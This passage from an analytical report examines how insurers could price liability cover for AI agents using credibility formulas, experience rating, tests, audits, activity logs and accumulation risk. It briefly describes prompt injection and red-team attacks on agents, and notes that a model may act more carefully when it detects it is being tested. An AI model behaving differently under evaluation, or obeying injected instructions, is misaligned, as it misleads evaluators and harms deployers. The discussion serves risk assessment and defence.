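The Bühlmann–Straub formula leads to the same conclusion. If deployers' true rates again vary by as much as their average, K is one divided by the average rate. K is therefore 20 agent-years for a claim that happens once in 20 agent-years, and 10,000 for a failure that happens once in 10,000. A history of 120 agent-years, which gets a weight of 86% for ordinary claims, would get about 1% for the rare failure.

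Group life insurers have a similar problem, because few people of working age die in any one year. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) reports mortality rates between 0.01% and 1%. When a standard method sorted groups by raw claims, it put groups with no deaths in the best risk class, and a single death could move a group from the best class to the worst. Applying credibility weights before sorting made the classes more stable in data from a large European insurer. The paper also rates whole economic sectors, because smaller groups have too few deaths to be classified with confidence. An insurer of AI agents could similarly use a deployer's own record to price common mistakes, and price rare failures across a whole category of deployments.

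### How workers' compensation treats large claims

The experience rating plan in US workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work, shows how insurers weigh a policyholder's own claims history. The plan is mandatory for employers whose premium is above a threshold, and the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) runs it in most states. NCCI calculates an experience modification for each employer, a number that multiplies the premium. A modification of 1.25 turns a premium of $100,000 into $125,000, and one of 0.75 turns it into $75,000.

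The plan splits each claim in two. According to NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide for employers from 2021, the first $18,000 is the primary loss in most states and anything above it is the excess loss. NCRB, the North Carolina Rate Bureau, publishes the formula term by term, and it simplifies to:

modification = (actual primary + W × actual excess + (1 − W) × expected excess + ballast) ÷ (expected primary + expected excess + ballast)

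W, the weight on the employer's own excess losses, is a small percentage for small employers and rises with the employer's size. NCCI adds the ballast to both the numerator and denominator to keep the result close to 1, much as K does in the Bühlmann–Straub formula.

NCCI gives the example of an employer with expected losses of $176,190, a W of 0.14 and a ballast of $47,400. The employer's actual losses were $100,569, or 43% less than expected, but its modification is 1.00, so it gets no discount. Only its excess losses were lower than expected, and the formula gives those a credibility weight of 11%. Its primary losses, which get a weight of 79%, were $68,584 against an expected $56,172, and this offset the effect of the lower excess losses.

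Adding more injury claims to the same employer's record shows the effect more clearly. NCCI caps how much of any single claim can count, and the table uses the $250,000 cap from NCCI's guide.

| Claims added | Total cost | Amount that counts | Rise in the modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0.22 |
| One of $50,000 | $50,000 | $22,480 | 0.10 |
| One of $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,480 | 0.23 |

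Ten small claims raise this employer's premiums almost as much as one claim ten times their total size. NCCI designed the plan this way because an accident's cost depends largely on chance factors, such as the injured worker's age and number of dependants, while the fact that it happened is a better guide to the future. Any of ten small accidents could have been serious in slightly different circumstances. The plan therefore mainly measures how often an employer has ordinary claims. NCCI has since rewritten the manual, but without substantive rule changes that would affect premiums (O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues, 2024, *NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance*).

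This reasoning applies to agents only where small and large losses have the same cause. An agent that sometimes pays the wrong supplier might send $200 or $200,000, so frequent small errors suggest that a large one is more likely. But misquoted refund policies are little help in predicting whether an agent would delete a production database or follow instructions hidden in a malicious email. An insurer that copied the workers' compensation formula for agents would need to group claims by type of failure before treating small ones as a sign of large ones, and would have to charge for the largest losses almost entirely through the class rate.

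### Whether the record still describes the same agent

In the examples so far, the agent stays the same while its record builds up. A haulage firm replaces its drivers a few at a time, so last year's claims mostly concern people who still work there, but a deployer can replace the model behind all its agents overnight. Trout and colleagues make a similar comparison with office staff, who can fall for a fraudulent email just as an agent can but do not all change their behaviour on the same day.

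Old claims keep some of their value after such a change, because a record reflects the deployer as well as the model. A company that reviews large payments before they go out will probably keep doing so with the next version. How useful the record remains depends on what has changed.

| Change | What old claims may still indicate | What they no longer indicate |
|---|---|---|
| New model | How well the deployer reviews work and limits damage | How often the agent makes each kind of mistake |
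| New prompt | Mistakes in tasks that the prompt leaves alone | Mistakes in tasks with new instructions |
| New tool | Mistakes in the agent's existing work | Losses caused through the tool |
| Wider permissions | How often the agent makes its usual mistakes | How much each mistake can cost |

Wider permissions are the easiest of these to allow for. If a deployer raises the refund an agent may approve from $500 to $50,000, the insurer can keep the old claim frequency and recalculate the severity, at least until customers or fraudsters start to exploit the higher limit. Actuaries routinely make such adjustments. Morris advises insurers to restate past losses for changes in rates, trends and the point at which cover starts before fitting any statistical model. A new AI model is harder to allow for because nobody knows in advance which mistakes it has stopped making and which it has started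 making.

Workers' compensation has rules for a comparable problem, a change in a business's ownership. The business's record generally passes to the new owner, and NCCI combines the records of businesses under the same majority ownership because it holds the owner responsible for safety. With agents, that responsibility is divided between the deployer, who controls permissions and oversight, and the model provider, who controls much of the agent's behaviour. Keeping the deployer's record through every change of model would therefore include mistakes made by retired models, but restarting it at each release would discard evidence about the deployer's own controls.

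Between these extremes, an insurer can keep old claims but give them less weight. Suppose the single agent in the example gets a new model every four months, and each release halves the weight of all earlier evidence. The current version contributes a third of an agent-year, the one before it a sixth, the one before that a twelfth, and so on. However long the agent runs, the total never exceeds two-thirds of an agent-year. That limits Z, and therefore the discount for a clean record, to 0.67 ÷ 20.67, or about 3%.

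Halving is an assumption, and a different assumption would change the answer. The last column of the table is calculated as if all 40 agents were fully independent, so it gives the upper limit for a deployer of that size.

| Weight that survives each release | Most agent-years one agent's record can be worth | Highest Z, one agent | Highest Z, 40 independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 2% | 40% |
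| 50% | 0.67 | 3% | 57% |
| 80% | 1.67 | 8% | 77% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 14% | 87% |

A deployer can face a large surcharge even when Z is low. If the single agent has run for a long time without a claim and then has one under its current version, the formula raises its price by 94%, because one claim in two-thirds of an agent-year is 30 times the class average. After three more releases without a claim, the surcharge falls to 9%. Under these assumptions, a deployer gains almost nothing from a long clean record but could see its price nearly double if a claim comes just before renewal. An insurer could cap the change in price, but it would then react less when an agent really has become worse.

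Existing plans would also react too slowly. NCCI leaves the most recent policy year out of its calculation so that insurers have time to value the claims. A modification that takes effect in January 2021 normally uses policies that began in January of 2017, 2018 and 2019. On the same timetable, the premium for an agent with a new release every four months would be based on a record that excluded its last three versions.

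### Evidence from motor insurers

Insurers with enough data can measure how quickly old claims lose their predictive value. Morris, an actuary, did this with the commercial motor insurance results of 96 US insurers from 1998 to 2007. Morris treated each insurer's whole motor business as one "account" and its yearly loss ratios as the account's record. Morris fitted models to the years 2001 to 2005, with earlier years as history, and used them to predict 2006 and 2007.

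The standard Bühlmann–Straub formula performed badly for the smallest third of accounts because it gave too little weight to their own records. Morris measured this with a calibration slope, which compares the actual differences between accounts with the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means the two match. For the small accounts the slope was 4.0 (90% interval 2.5 to 4.9), so they differed from one another about four times as much as the formula predicted.

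The cause was using a single K for all accounts. When Morris estimated K separately by account size, it was roughly 90 times as high for the largest third as for the smallest. A typical small account had a Z of 0.16 with the shared K and 0.85 with its group's K. Morris then built a model that jointly estimates the weight on an account's record, the rate at which older years lose influence, and the class rate. It brought the slope for small accounts to about 1.0 and reduced overall prediction error by 25% compared with the standard formula (90% interval: 7% to 42%).

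Old years lost influence at a rate that depended on size. Morris expresses this rate as a decay factor, the weight of each year relative to the year after it.

| Size of account | Decay factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.84 | 0.44 to 0.98 |
| Large | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.28 |

For large accounts, the most recent year's claims carried almost all the weight. These accounts have so many claims that one year is enough for a fairly precise estimate, and older years mostly add outdated information. Small accounts' claims vary widely from year to year, so averaging several years helps even if the older ones are somewhat out of date. The intervals for small and medium accounts overlap almost completely, and Morris does not treat the difference between them as real.

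An agent whose record loses half its weight every four months has a yearly decay factor of 0.125, almost the same as a large motor account's. But after discounting, the motor account still has thousands of recent claims, while the single agent has only two-thirds of an agent-year of experience. Deployers with few claims most need a long record, but they would lose most of it to model releases.

Morris warns, with good reason, against applying these decay factors to other portfolios. A "small" account here is an insurance company with up to about $1 million of motor premiums a year, so it still covers many customers. Morris dropped companies that lacked a full ten-year history, so the small accounts in the study may be unusually stable. Large accounts had 91% of the premiums and produced most of the overall gain. With several manual corrections, the standard formula came within 2.5% of the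 new model's accuracy, although it did worse on small accounts. In a second line of business, general liability, the new model was slightly less accurate than the standard formula.

SAIF's *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy*, a document from an Oregon insurer, however, describes proposed NCCI settings for workers' compensation that would, other things being equal, give more weight to large employers' records and less to small ones'. An insurer of agents therefore has to estimate K for its own business rather than assume that small records deserve more weight. Morris's method works best with five or more years of history per account, which no insurer of agents will have for some time.

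Morris's study also used losses as they stood ten years after each accident year, when nearly all the claims had been settled. But an insurer pricing an agent at renewal has to use a recent record that is still incomplete, so the claims most relevant to the current model are the most likely to be missing.

### Whether agents change too fast for claims-based pricing

Trout and colleagues argue that advanced AI is "too fast-moving for actuarial models that lag behind reality". They point out that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, and that new uses, safeguards and vulnerabilities appear at a similar pace. They estimate that developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for agents and ten years for cars. They would rather base prices on tests of the current system. That approach would benefit AIUC, which sells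 cover tied to audits. But they say only that actuarial models will struggle "on their own", and they expect claims data to supply frequencies eventually.

Defenders of credibility methods can reply that the formula already allows for rapid change. As an agent's record becomes less relevant, the insurer discounts it, Z falls and the price moves toward the class rate, which is what a new policyholder pays. Rapid change therefore makes a deployer's record less useful, but the method still works if the insurer discounts old claims quickly enough.

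A second reply is that experience rating requires only that deployers who were worse than average tend to remain so, not that claim rates stay the same. If a better model halved every deployer's claims, the class rate would fall by half, and a deployer with twice the average number of claims could still have twice the average. Morris used relative results, dividing each insurer's loss ratio by the market average for that year. The growth in task length that Trout and colleagues cite shows a change in what agents in general can do, but not whether the deployers with the most claims under one model also have the most under the next.

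Poor oversight and excessive permissions can persist through many model releases, which would keep claim rates high for the same deployers. But if most claims come from faults in the model, a release could fix one deployer's main problem and create a new one for another. An insurer could test whether the differences between deployers persist by comparing its customers' relative claim rates before and after a major release. No insurer appears to have published such a comparison for agents.

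Both replies depend on the insurer having a good class rate to fall back on, but a class rate drawn from old claims also goes out of date. Even workers' compensation has had this problem. NCCI left the boundary between primary and excess losses at $5,000 for years while the average claim became much more expensive, and the plan became less accurate until NCCI raised the boundary. For agents, a similar failure to update could do damage within months.

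Insuring many agents can solve part of the problem. A class of 10,000 agents with 0.05 claims per agent-year would produce about 167 claims in the four months between releases. If those claims were independent and reported promptly, the insurer could estimate the class average to within about 13% at 90% confidence, using no data from earlier models. It could therefore keep its rate for ordinary mistakes fairly current. A failure that happens once in 10,000 agent-years would occur in the same class an average of once every three releases, so the insurer would need other evidence to set that part of the rate, such as tests of the current version.

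## Pricing from tests, audits and activity logs when claims are few

An insurer can test an agent on the day its model changes, before the new version has had time to cause any claims. Freddie Scarratt of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted in The Royal Gazette, said insurers can underwrite AI liability by studying lawsuits to estimate frequency and severity, or by connecting to customers' systems and stress-testing them.

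According to *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article by the consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, sellers of AI cover use different kinds of evidence. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks before it insures a system, and Testudo works from litigation data. A much larger group of insurers sells technology companies ordinary professional liability cover with an AI endorsement, and sets the price from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims without testing the AI.

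### From test results to a premium

The formula that Trout and colleagues propose has a place for test results in several of its terms:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Without claims, the probability of a loss is hard to estimate. Trout and colleagues would estimate it from performance evaluations, which run the deployer's own system on tasks like those it does at work and count the failures. Like a claims table, the results give a frequency for each kind of failure, but they describe one current system rather than an industry's past average. Two companies can build on the same model and get very different failure rates, depending on the instructions they give it, the data it looks up and the checks around it.

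To estimate severity, an insurer can start with what similar human mistakes cost. For example, a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal problem as an employee who does so. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, helps set the top of the range of possible losses. Testers try to make the agent leak its most sensitive data or carry out the most damaging instruction they can get it to accept. The results show how bad a loss could be, but not how often one will happen. If 3 in 100 attempts to make an agent pay a fake invoice succeed, the number of claims still depends on how often fraudsters try.

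Exposure would come from usage data, much as commercial motor insurers use devices that record driving. Light users would then stop subsidising heavy ones.

The system-features term adjusts the price for safeguards, such as defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Some defences, like the CaMeL design, separate the agent's instructions from outside data, while others try to recognise attacks and can miss new kinds. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less for agents that use separation, the stronger defence. They note that cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and that nuclear insurers' prices can differ by about 40% after engineering inspections.

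The sector term raises the price where mistakes cost more, so it is higher for financial services than for retail stock control. The last multiplier is a loading for failures that many policyholders share.

The table applies the formula to the deployer with 40 agents, assuming each agent handles 20,000 tasks a year. An evaluation of 80,000 sample tasks finds 100 failures. One failure in 500 leads to a paid claim, as in the earlier invented figures. The three adjustment factors and the profit margin are also invented.

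| Term | Evidence | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | One failure in 800 tasks, one claim in 500 failures | One claim in 400,000 tasks | |
| Exposure | Usage data | 800,000 tasks a year | 2 claims |
| Severity | Similar human errors and adversarial tests | $9,750 after deductible and limit | $19,500 |
| System features | Strong defences against prompt injection | × 0.9 | $17,550 |
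| Sector | Financial services | × 1.2 | $21,060 |
| Accumulation loading | Judgement | × 1.1 | $23,166 |
| Profit margin | 10% | ÷ 0.9 | $25,740 |

With 100 failures in the evaluation, the insurer can estimate the failure rate to within about 16% at 90% confidence, provided the sample resembles real work. The share of failures that lead to claims is much less certain. If one failure in 250 led to a claim, the premium would double, and the insurer cannot determine from a test which ratio is right.

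The formula also leaves out the insurer's expenses, including the cost of testing, and it can count the same safeguard twice. A filter that stops bad payments already lowers the failure rate in an evaluation, so an insurer that also gives a discount for the filter charges too little. The features term should cover only what the tests miss, such as how quickly the deployer can shut an agent down.

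### How fire insurers price from inspections

Property insurers have long used inspections to set prices. Trout and colleagues cite two ISO schedules. The first, which descends from a 1915 schedule, scores a community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5 points, based on its emergency communications, its water supply, and its fire department's equipment and training. Buildings in communities with better fire protection get lower premiums. The second uses more than 1,200 data points to score how well a community adopts and enforces building codes.

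Trout and colleagues want a similar score for agents that combines safeguards, monitoring, performance in stress tests and the deployer's governance. They argue that the fire and building schedules work, citing an estimate that updated building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. That figure supports the codes more than the scores, because a community could benefit greatly from a new code even if the schedule scored it inaccurately.

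FM, a US mutual insurer that covers large industrial properties, relies much more on engineering. Its history began in 1835, when the mill owner Zachariah Allen reduced the fire risk at a Rhode Island textile mill and asked for a lower premium. The insurer refused because it spread losses across all its customers regardless of their individual records. Allen and other mill owners founded their own insurer for safer factories, and over its first 14 years they paid about half what other insurers charged.

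FM now has nearly 2,000 engineers, according to FM's *Our organization*. They inspect customers' sites and recommend improvements. Fortune (2014) described RiskMark, a service that scores each of a customer's locations on what FM's chief engineer called the drivers of "the severity of loss at a location". An actuarial estimate might treat any 1960 building as riskier in a storm than a 2005 one, but an FM engineer would know if the owner had strengthened the older building.

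FM's chief executive at the time, Shivan Subramaniam, gave that example to Dankwa (2006), in *RIMS*. He also said that sites that had followed FM's recommendations suffered about an eighth as much damage from Hurricane Katrina as those that had not, and that FM's claims and expenses for 2005 came to only around 70% of its premiums. Both figures are the company's own, and Dankwa does not mention any adjustment for wind speed or for other differences between the sites. Owners who paid for stronger roofs may already have had better buildings.

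The method suits buildings because a sprinkler that works during an inspection will probably still work next year, and two panels of the same material burn in much the same way. FM's predecessors also learned what to inspect from their own fires, sharing information about losses and using it to write recommendations for similar factories. An insurer of agents can copy the inspections now, but it does not yet have the loss records it needs to work out which features matter most.

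### Audits first, usage data later

Insurers cannot rely on applicants' descriptions of their own safeguards. According to Proeve, cyber insurers used to ask whether a company had multi-factor authentication, and about half of the companies that ticked "yes" had not set it up properly. The ransomware attacks of 2020 and 2021 led insurers to start checking.

Trout and colleagues expect insurers of agents to begin with audits, as AIUC already does. The initial audit would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and legal policies. Testers would repeat the evaluations and attacks every quarter or so, using the latest methods, and auditors would repeat the full review every year. A company that failed any part would get time to fix the problem before a second round. If it did not fix the problem, the insurer could raise its premium or refuse to renew.

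Such audits are too expensive for many small customers, so in a second stage insurers would get data from cloud companies and model providers. A provider could report which model version a customer uses, whether content filters are on, how often the provider blocks the customer's requests, and how often an agent takes high-impact actions such as payments. It could also report broad changes in use, such as a customer-service agent starting to give financial advice, and the insurer could then adjust the price without waiting for a claim.

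An insurer can also use usage data to check that the version it tested is the version in use and that the agent's actual tasks resemble those in the test. But a provider sees only what passes through its own service, so it may not know, for example, that a customer has a person review every payment before release.

Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance as evidence that active monitoring lowers loss ratios. The quarter of large cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios consistently had ratios more than 20% below the market average. This is weak evidence, because ranking insurers by loss ratio always produces a best quarter, even if the differences are due to luck. They also note that Beazley and Corvus, two insurers known for combining cover with security services, report low loss ratios. This is more relevant, though two companies are a small sample.

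### Pricing a single task from its log

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose insuring each "episode", which consists of one customer, one task and the log of what the agent did on that task. This unit is much smaller than a company or an agent. They argue that an insurer should not charge one price for a model, because the same action can be harmless for one customer and very expensive for another. In their simulation, the average value of the assets at stake is $2,000 for a customer with read-only access and $250,000 for a financial operations team.

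Fixed rules turn the log into an expected claim, with no AI model acting as judge. A program sorts the agent's actions into classes such as reading, writing, sending messages, moving money and deleting. It then scores each action on five features: how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened in the task, and how clearly the log links any harm to the agent. The formula is:

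action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four features

Reading a file changes nothing, so the action's irreversibility and score are both zero. The log's overall risk score combines the average score of all actions with the average of the worst ones, so many harmless steps do not hide a dangerous one.

In the paper's worked example, an agent fixes a bug in how software reads dates and then runs a migration that overwrites records in a live database. Its other eight actions, mostly reading files, score zero.

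| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the migration | 0.90 × 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Average over all ten actions | (0.62 + 0.08) ÷ 10 | 0.07 |
| Risk score for the log | 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Probability of failure | 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6 × 0.29)) | 22% |
| Expected loss | 22.1% × $29,200 at stake | $6,453 |
| Premium | 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 | $12,324 |

The $18,327 is roughly the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, and including part of it gives the insurer a margin for bad years. For an actual policy, the method also accounts for the deductible, the limit, any share the customer keeps, and the difficulty of proving that the agent caused the loss.

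The numbers 3 and 6 in the probability step are default settings rather than estimates from a record of failed migrations. At a 22% failure rate, a company that ran one such migration every working day would have about 55 failures a year. Still, the example shows how a safeguard could change the price. The paper's default irreversibility for a database insert with rollback is 0.20, and if that value applied to the migration, the expected loss would fall to about $2,000.

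### What Xu and colleagues tested

Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims to study, so they simulated a portfolio of 25,000 episodes. A flat price for all customers differed from an episode's expected loss by $17,700 on average. Setting the price from the customer, task and activity log reduced the average error to $569. Under the flat price, low-exposure customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while the price for financial deployments was up to $55,000 too low.

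The simulation made accurate pricing much easier than it would be in practice. It first drew each episode's true probability of failure and then generated the log from that number with some random noise, so the log largely revealed the probability. It also priced each episode using that episode's completed log. An insurer quoting a premium in advance would not have that log and would have to use logs from earlier tasks. Stakes also ranged from $2,000 to $250,000, so knowing only the type of customer would improve on a flat price.

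A test on real logs gave a more modest result. Xu and colleagues applied their risk score to 5,000 runs from SWE-smith, a public collection of coding-agent logs. In pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run got the higher risk score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network trained on the raw sequence of actions reached 68%, but Xu and colleagues accept the lower accuracy because customers and claims adjusters can inspect the rules behind their score.

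The paper then used 1,000 SWE-smith logs to test whether checking risky actions in advance could prevent large losses. Checks on 19% of episodes reduced the average loss in the worst 5% by 72%, to about $3,100. More accurate pricing alone left these losses unchanged, because a premium moves the cost to the insurer without preventing the loss. The agents' actions were real, but the paper assigned the dollar losses by rule and assumed how much of each loss a check would prevent.

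An expert who reviewed 300 of these logs accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. The expert saw the suggested labels first, which makes agreement more likely than if the expert had labelled the logs independently. The expert fully endorsed the explanation of the loss for only 54% of the logs and marked the rest as partly right. Xu and colleagues say the audit supports the direction of their labels but does not validate the dollar amounts.

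| Result | Agent's actions | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing error falls from $17,700 to $569 | Simulated | Simulated |
| Largest losses fall by 72% | Real | Assigned by rule |
| Expert accepts 295 of 300 labels | Real | Assigned by rule |
| Score rates the failed run as riskier 64% of the time | Real | None, only success or failure at the task |

Better information did not make the simulated insurer solvent. When the premium formula did not properly allow for very bad outcomes, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in at most 4.5% of simulated periods. Adding the full average of the worst 5% of losses raised this to 79.8%, but made cover so expensive that, without checks on the agent, only about half of the episodes were still worth insuring.

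The paper's main theorem concerns how much data the method needs. Pricing from logs reliably beats a flat price once the number of past episodes reaches a level roughly proportional to:

B⁴ × R⁴ × d ÷ Δ²

B is the largest possible loss, R limits the size of the feature values, and d is the number of features that describe a log. Δ measures how much expected losses vary among episodes that would all get the same flat price. Doubling B while Δ stays the same multiplies the amount of history required by 16. An agent with a defined role has a fixed type of task and limited permissions, which limits d. For a general-purpose agent, d has no such limit, so the theorem cannot guarantee that a given amount of history, however large, is enough.

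The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, not the minimum, so it does not prove that nobody can price a general-purpose agent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that software could compress such an agent's logs into fewer features, but object that neither the customer nor a claims adjuster could then tell which activities the policy covered. The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent and that their distribution does not change. A new model release changes that distribution, so even an agent in a narrow role may need a new history.

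### Whether evaluations can price risk

Gallagher Re concluded in a June 2026 report that current AI evaluations were not designed for underwriting and are unfit for it, according to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026). Pocock, in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, writes that methods for benchmarking AI, in which developers compare models on standard sets of tasks, will have to change considerably.

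*Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores are of limited use in pricing. Top models score about 95% on one well-known science test and 98% on a programming test, which leaves little room to tell good risks from bad. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, so scores can rise without the models getting better at real work. A model with a high score can still make inconsistent decisions or misread instructions. Current methods also do not measure whether many customers' agents would fail together.

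Most of this argument is against benchmarks, and Trout and colleagues largely agree with it. They call benchmarks "blunt instruments" that are more useful for initially sorting applicants than for pricing a particular deployment. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re wants tests that use real-world inputs and attacks, are repeated after updates, and measure how models fail and how consistent their decisions are. These tests resemble the performance evaluations and red teaming that Trout and colleagues propose. The two sides mainly disagree about whether testing is already good enough to base a price on.

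Better tests are also expensive. Gallagher Re reports that it cost just under $5,000 to run one broad set of benchmarks on one model. If a test of the deployer's own system cost the same, four a year would come to almost $20,000, compared with the premium of $25,740 in the example above. Insurers could use the results of one test for all customers that use the same model, but they would lose the information about each customer's own system, and that information is the main advantage of testing.

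Gallagher Re is also concerned about access to models. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners, and Pocock argues that insurers cannot meaningfully price a model that independent evaluators cannot test. This matters for insuring those partners, but less for insuring most deployers, whose agents run on models that anyone can pay to use and test.

According to Proeve, an insurer pricing from test scores needs evidence that the scores predict how often losses occur, and that it can use this frequency to estimate the cost of those losses and the risk of a whole portfolio. Proeve had seen no public demonstration of this. A measured hallucination rate also changes with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using the model, so two insurers could test the same agent and reach different prices. The studies by Trout and colleagues and by Xu and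 colleagues do not provide the missing evidence, since neither compares test scores with paid claims.

Proeve also objects that Armilla and AIUC evaluate the systems they insure, so their results are not independent. Trout and colleagues see insurers' financial stake as a reason to trust their evaluations, since an insurer that rates a bad system too highly has to pay the resulting claims. But this argument is weaker for managing general agents such as Armilla and AIUC, which risk little or no capital of their own.

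An independent evaluator, which Proeve compares to a credit rating agency, could help with two other problems. Customers fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers may prefer not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it could face a claim itself. Trout and colleagues would encourage customers to share more data by offering "meaningfully lower premiums" for deeper access. This might work, but it would not remove the insurer's legal risk.

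Finally, an agent may behave differently when tested. Test accounts often have invented names and no history, and a model that detects these clues may be more careful than it would be at work. A deployer can also tighten permissions before an audit and loosen them afterwards, though usage data can reveal the change. An insurer can look for changed behaviour by comparing failure rates in tests with those in logs of real work, although real failures are harder to spot because the right answer hasn't been set in advance.

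### Correcting test results with claims

An insurer can start with the test-based estimate and revise it with claims, using the credibility formula with that estimate in place of the class rate. The more the insurer trusts the tests, the higher it sets K.

Suppose tests of a new version predict 0.03 claims per agent-year. In the four months before the next release, the deployer's 40 agents provide about 13 agent-years of experience. If their claims are independent, the revised rates are:

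| Trust in the tests | No claims | One claim |
|---|---|---|
| Low (K = 20) | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| Medium (K = 50) | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| High (K = 200) | 0.028 | 0.033 |

To choose K properly, the insurer needs to know how far off test-based predictions have been. Nobody has published such figures for agents, so the insurer should start with a low K unless it has good private evidence. It may also want a high loading for uncertainty.

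Claims from the whole portfolio are more useful for correcting the tests than any one customer's record. If 10,000 agents have an average predicted rate of 0.03 claims a year, the insurer expects 100 claims in four months. If 150 arrive, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the insurer can raise all its test-based estimates by half. This would correct for a model that is more careful when tested, if it is so to the same degree in every test, or for a wrong guess about how many failures lead to claims. It would not show whether the tests rank customers correctly, so the insurer also has to check whether customers with worse results had more claims. If they did not, it should stop giving discounts for good scores, even if total claims match the prediction.

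Xu and colleagues' method allows both corrections. Their probability formula has a constant (3 in the worked example) that raises or lowers the estimate for every log, and a multiplier (6) that determines how much a riskier log increases it. They suggest setting both numbers from scenarios at first and updating them as claims, near misses and failed tasks accumulate. The multiplier may need to change sign. In customer service, some failures happen because a policy stops the agent from acting, so a log with few risky actions can be a sign of failure.

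Zhu recommends a similar mix of evidence while claims are few. An insurer would list what each agent can do, assess the controls around it and write a set of loss scenarios. It would estimate the cost of each scenario from claims in related lines, such as cyber and professional liability, and identify which customers depend on the same suppliers. This approach can cover scenarios that a test would rarely trigger, but the insurer still has to guess how often each one happens.

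Combining the two sources could also make frequent model releases less of a problem. After a release, the insurer would retest the agent to get a new failure rate but keep its estimate of how often test failures lead to claims. If one failure in 500 led to a claim under the old model, that ratio might hold for the new model even if failures became half as common. The ratio could also change, for example if the new model made fewer small mistakes but just as many expensive ones, or became better at recognising tests. To find out, the insurer has to store each policy's test results and model version, then match them to claims that may arrive a year or two later.

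## Losses that hit many policyholders at once

Claims records and tests both help an insurer estimate how often a single agent goes wrong. An insurer with thousands of policies must also consider how many agents could go wrong at once, because a company that can easily pay 100 unrelated claims a year may fail if 3,000 arrive in one week. This accumulation risk is almost invisible in claims records until such an event happens.

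### Why pooling works for separate losses

If an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss, it expects 100 claims a year, which cost $10 million in total, or $1,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, the yearly cost has a standard deviation of about $1 million, so it usually falls within 10% or 20% of the average. A company that faced the same risk alone would lose nothing in most years and $100,000 in a bad one.

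With N independent policies, the variation in an insurer's total cost, relative to the expected total, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The expected total grows in proportion to N, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √N, because good luck at some companies offsets bad luck at others. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies the same rule to fixed-fee software subscriptions, where the provider needs a smaller reserve per user as the number of users grows. The rule holds only if a loss at one customer doesn't make a loss at another more likely.

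### What a shared failure adds

Suppose instead that all 10,000 policyholders run agents on the same model. Each still has a 1% chance of an ordinary loss, but each year there is also a 1% chance that a faulty update costs 3,000 of them $100,000 each. That event would cost $300 million, as much as 30 years of ordinary claims. Averaged over all years and policies, it adds $300 to the yearly cost of each policy, so the true pure premium is $1,300.

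Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variation that no amount of pooling can remove. Let q be the yearly chance of the shared failure, m₀ the average loss per policy in an ordinary year, and m₁ the average in a failure year. In a very large portfolio, the luck of individual policyholders cancels out, so the average loss is almost exactly m₀ or m₁. The long-run mean is m₀ + q(m₁ − m₀). An ordinary year is below this mean by q(m₁ − m₀), and a failure year is above it by (1 − q)(m₁ − m₀). Squaring these distances and weighting each by how often that kind of year occurs gives the variance:

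(1 − q) × q²(m₁ − m₀)² + q × (1 − q)²(m₁ − m₀)² = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

The result does not depend on the number of policies. In the example, m₀ is $1,000 and m₁ is $31,000, so the standard deviation cannot fall below √(0.01 × 0.99) × $30,000, or about $2,985 per policy.

| Number of policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, ordinary claims only | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $310 | $3,000 |
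| 10,000 | $100 | $2,990 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $2,980 |

For the insurer with 10,000 policies, the standard deviation of the yearly total rises from about $1 million to about $30 million. Even that figure describes the risk poorly, because no year's total is $30 million away from the average. The total is about $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and about $310 million in the other year.

The insurer's own ten-year record would hardly ever lead it to the true pure premium of $1,300. About nine times in ten, the record would contain no shared failure. It would then have around 1,000 ordinary claims, close to the 1,082 that Mowbray's standard requires for full credibility, and would put the pure premium within about 5% of $1,000. The insurer would have good statistical grounds for confidence in a price that is 23% too low. If the failure happened once in those ten years, the record would put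 the pure premium at about $4,000, roughly three times the true cost.

Charging $1,300 would not be enough either. To survive the failure, the insurer needs about $300 million that it can pay out at short notice. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must pay them an extra $24 million a year, or $2,400 per policy, which is eight times the expected cost of the failure. An insurer can reduce this charge if the same capital also backs unrelated risks, but an insurer specializing in AI agents has few of those.

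### Ten clean years are ten trials

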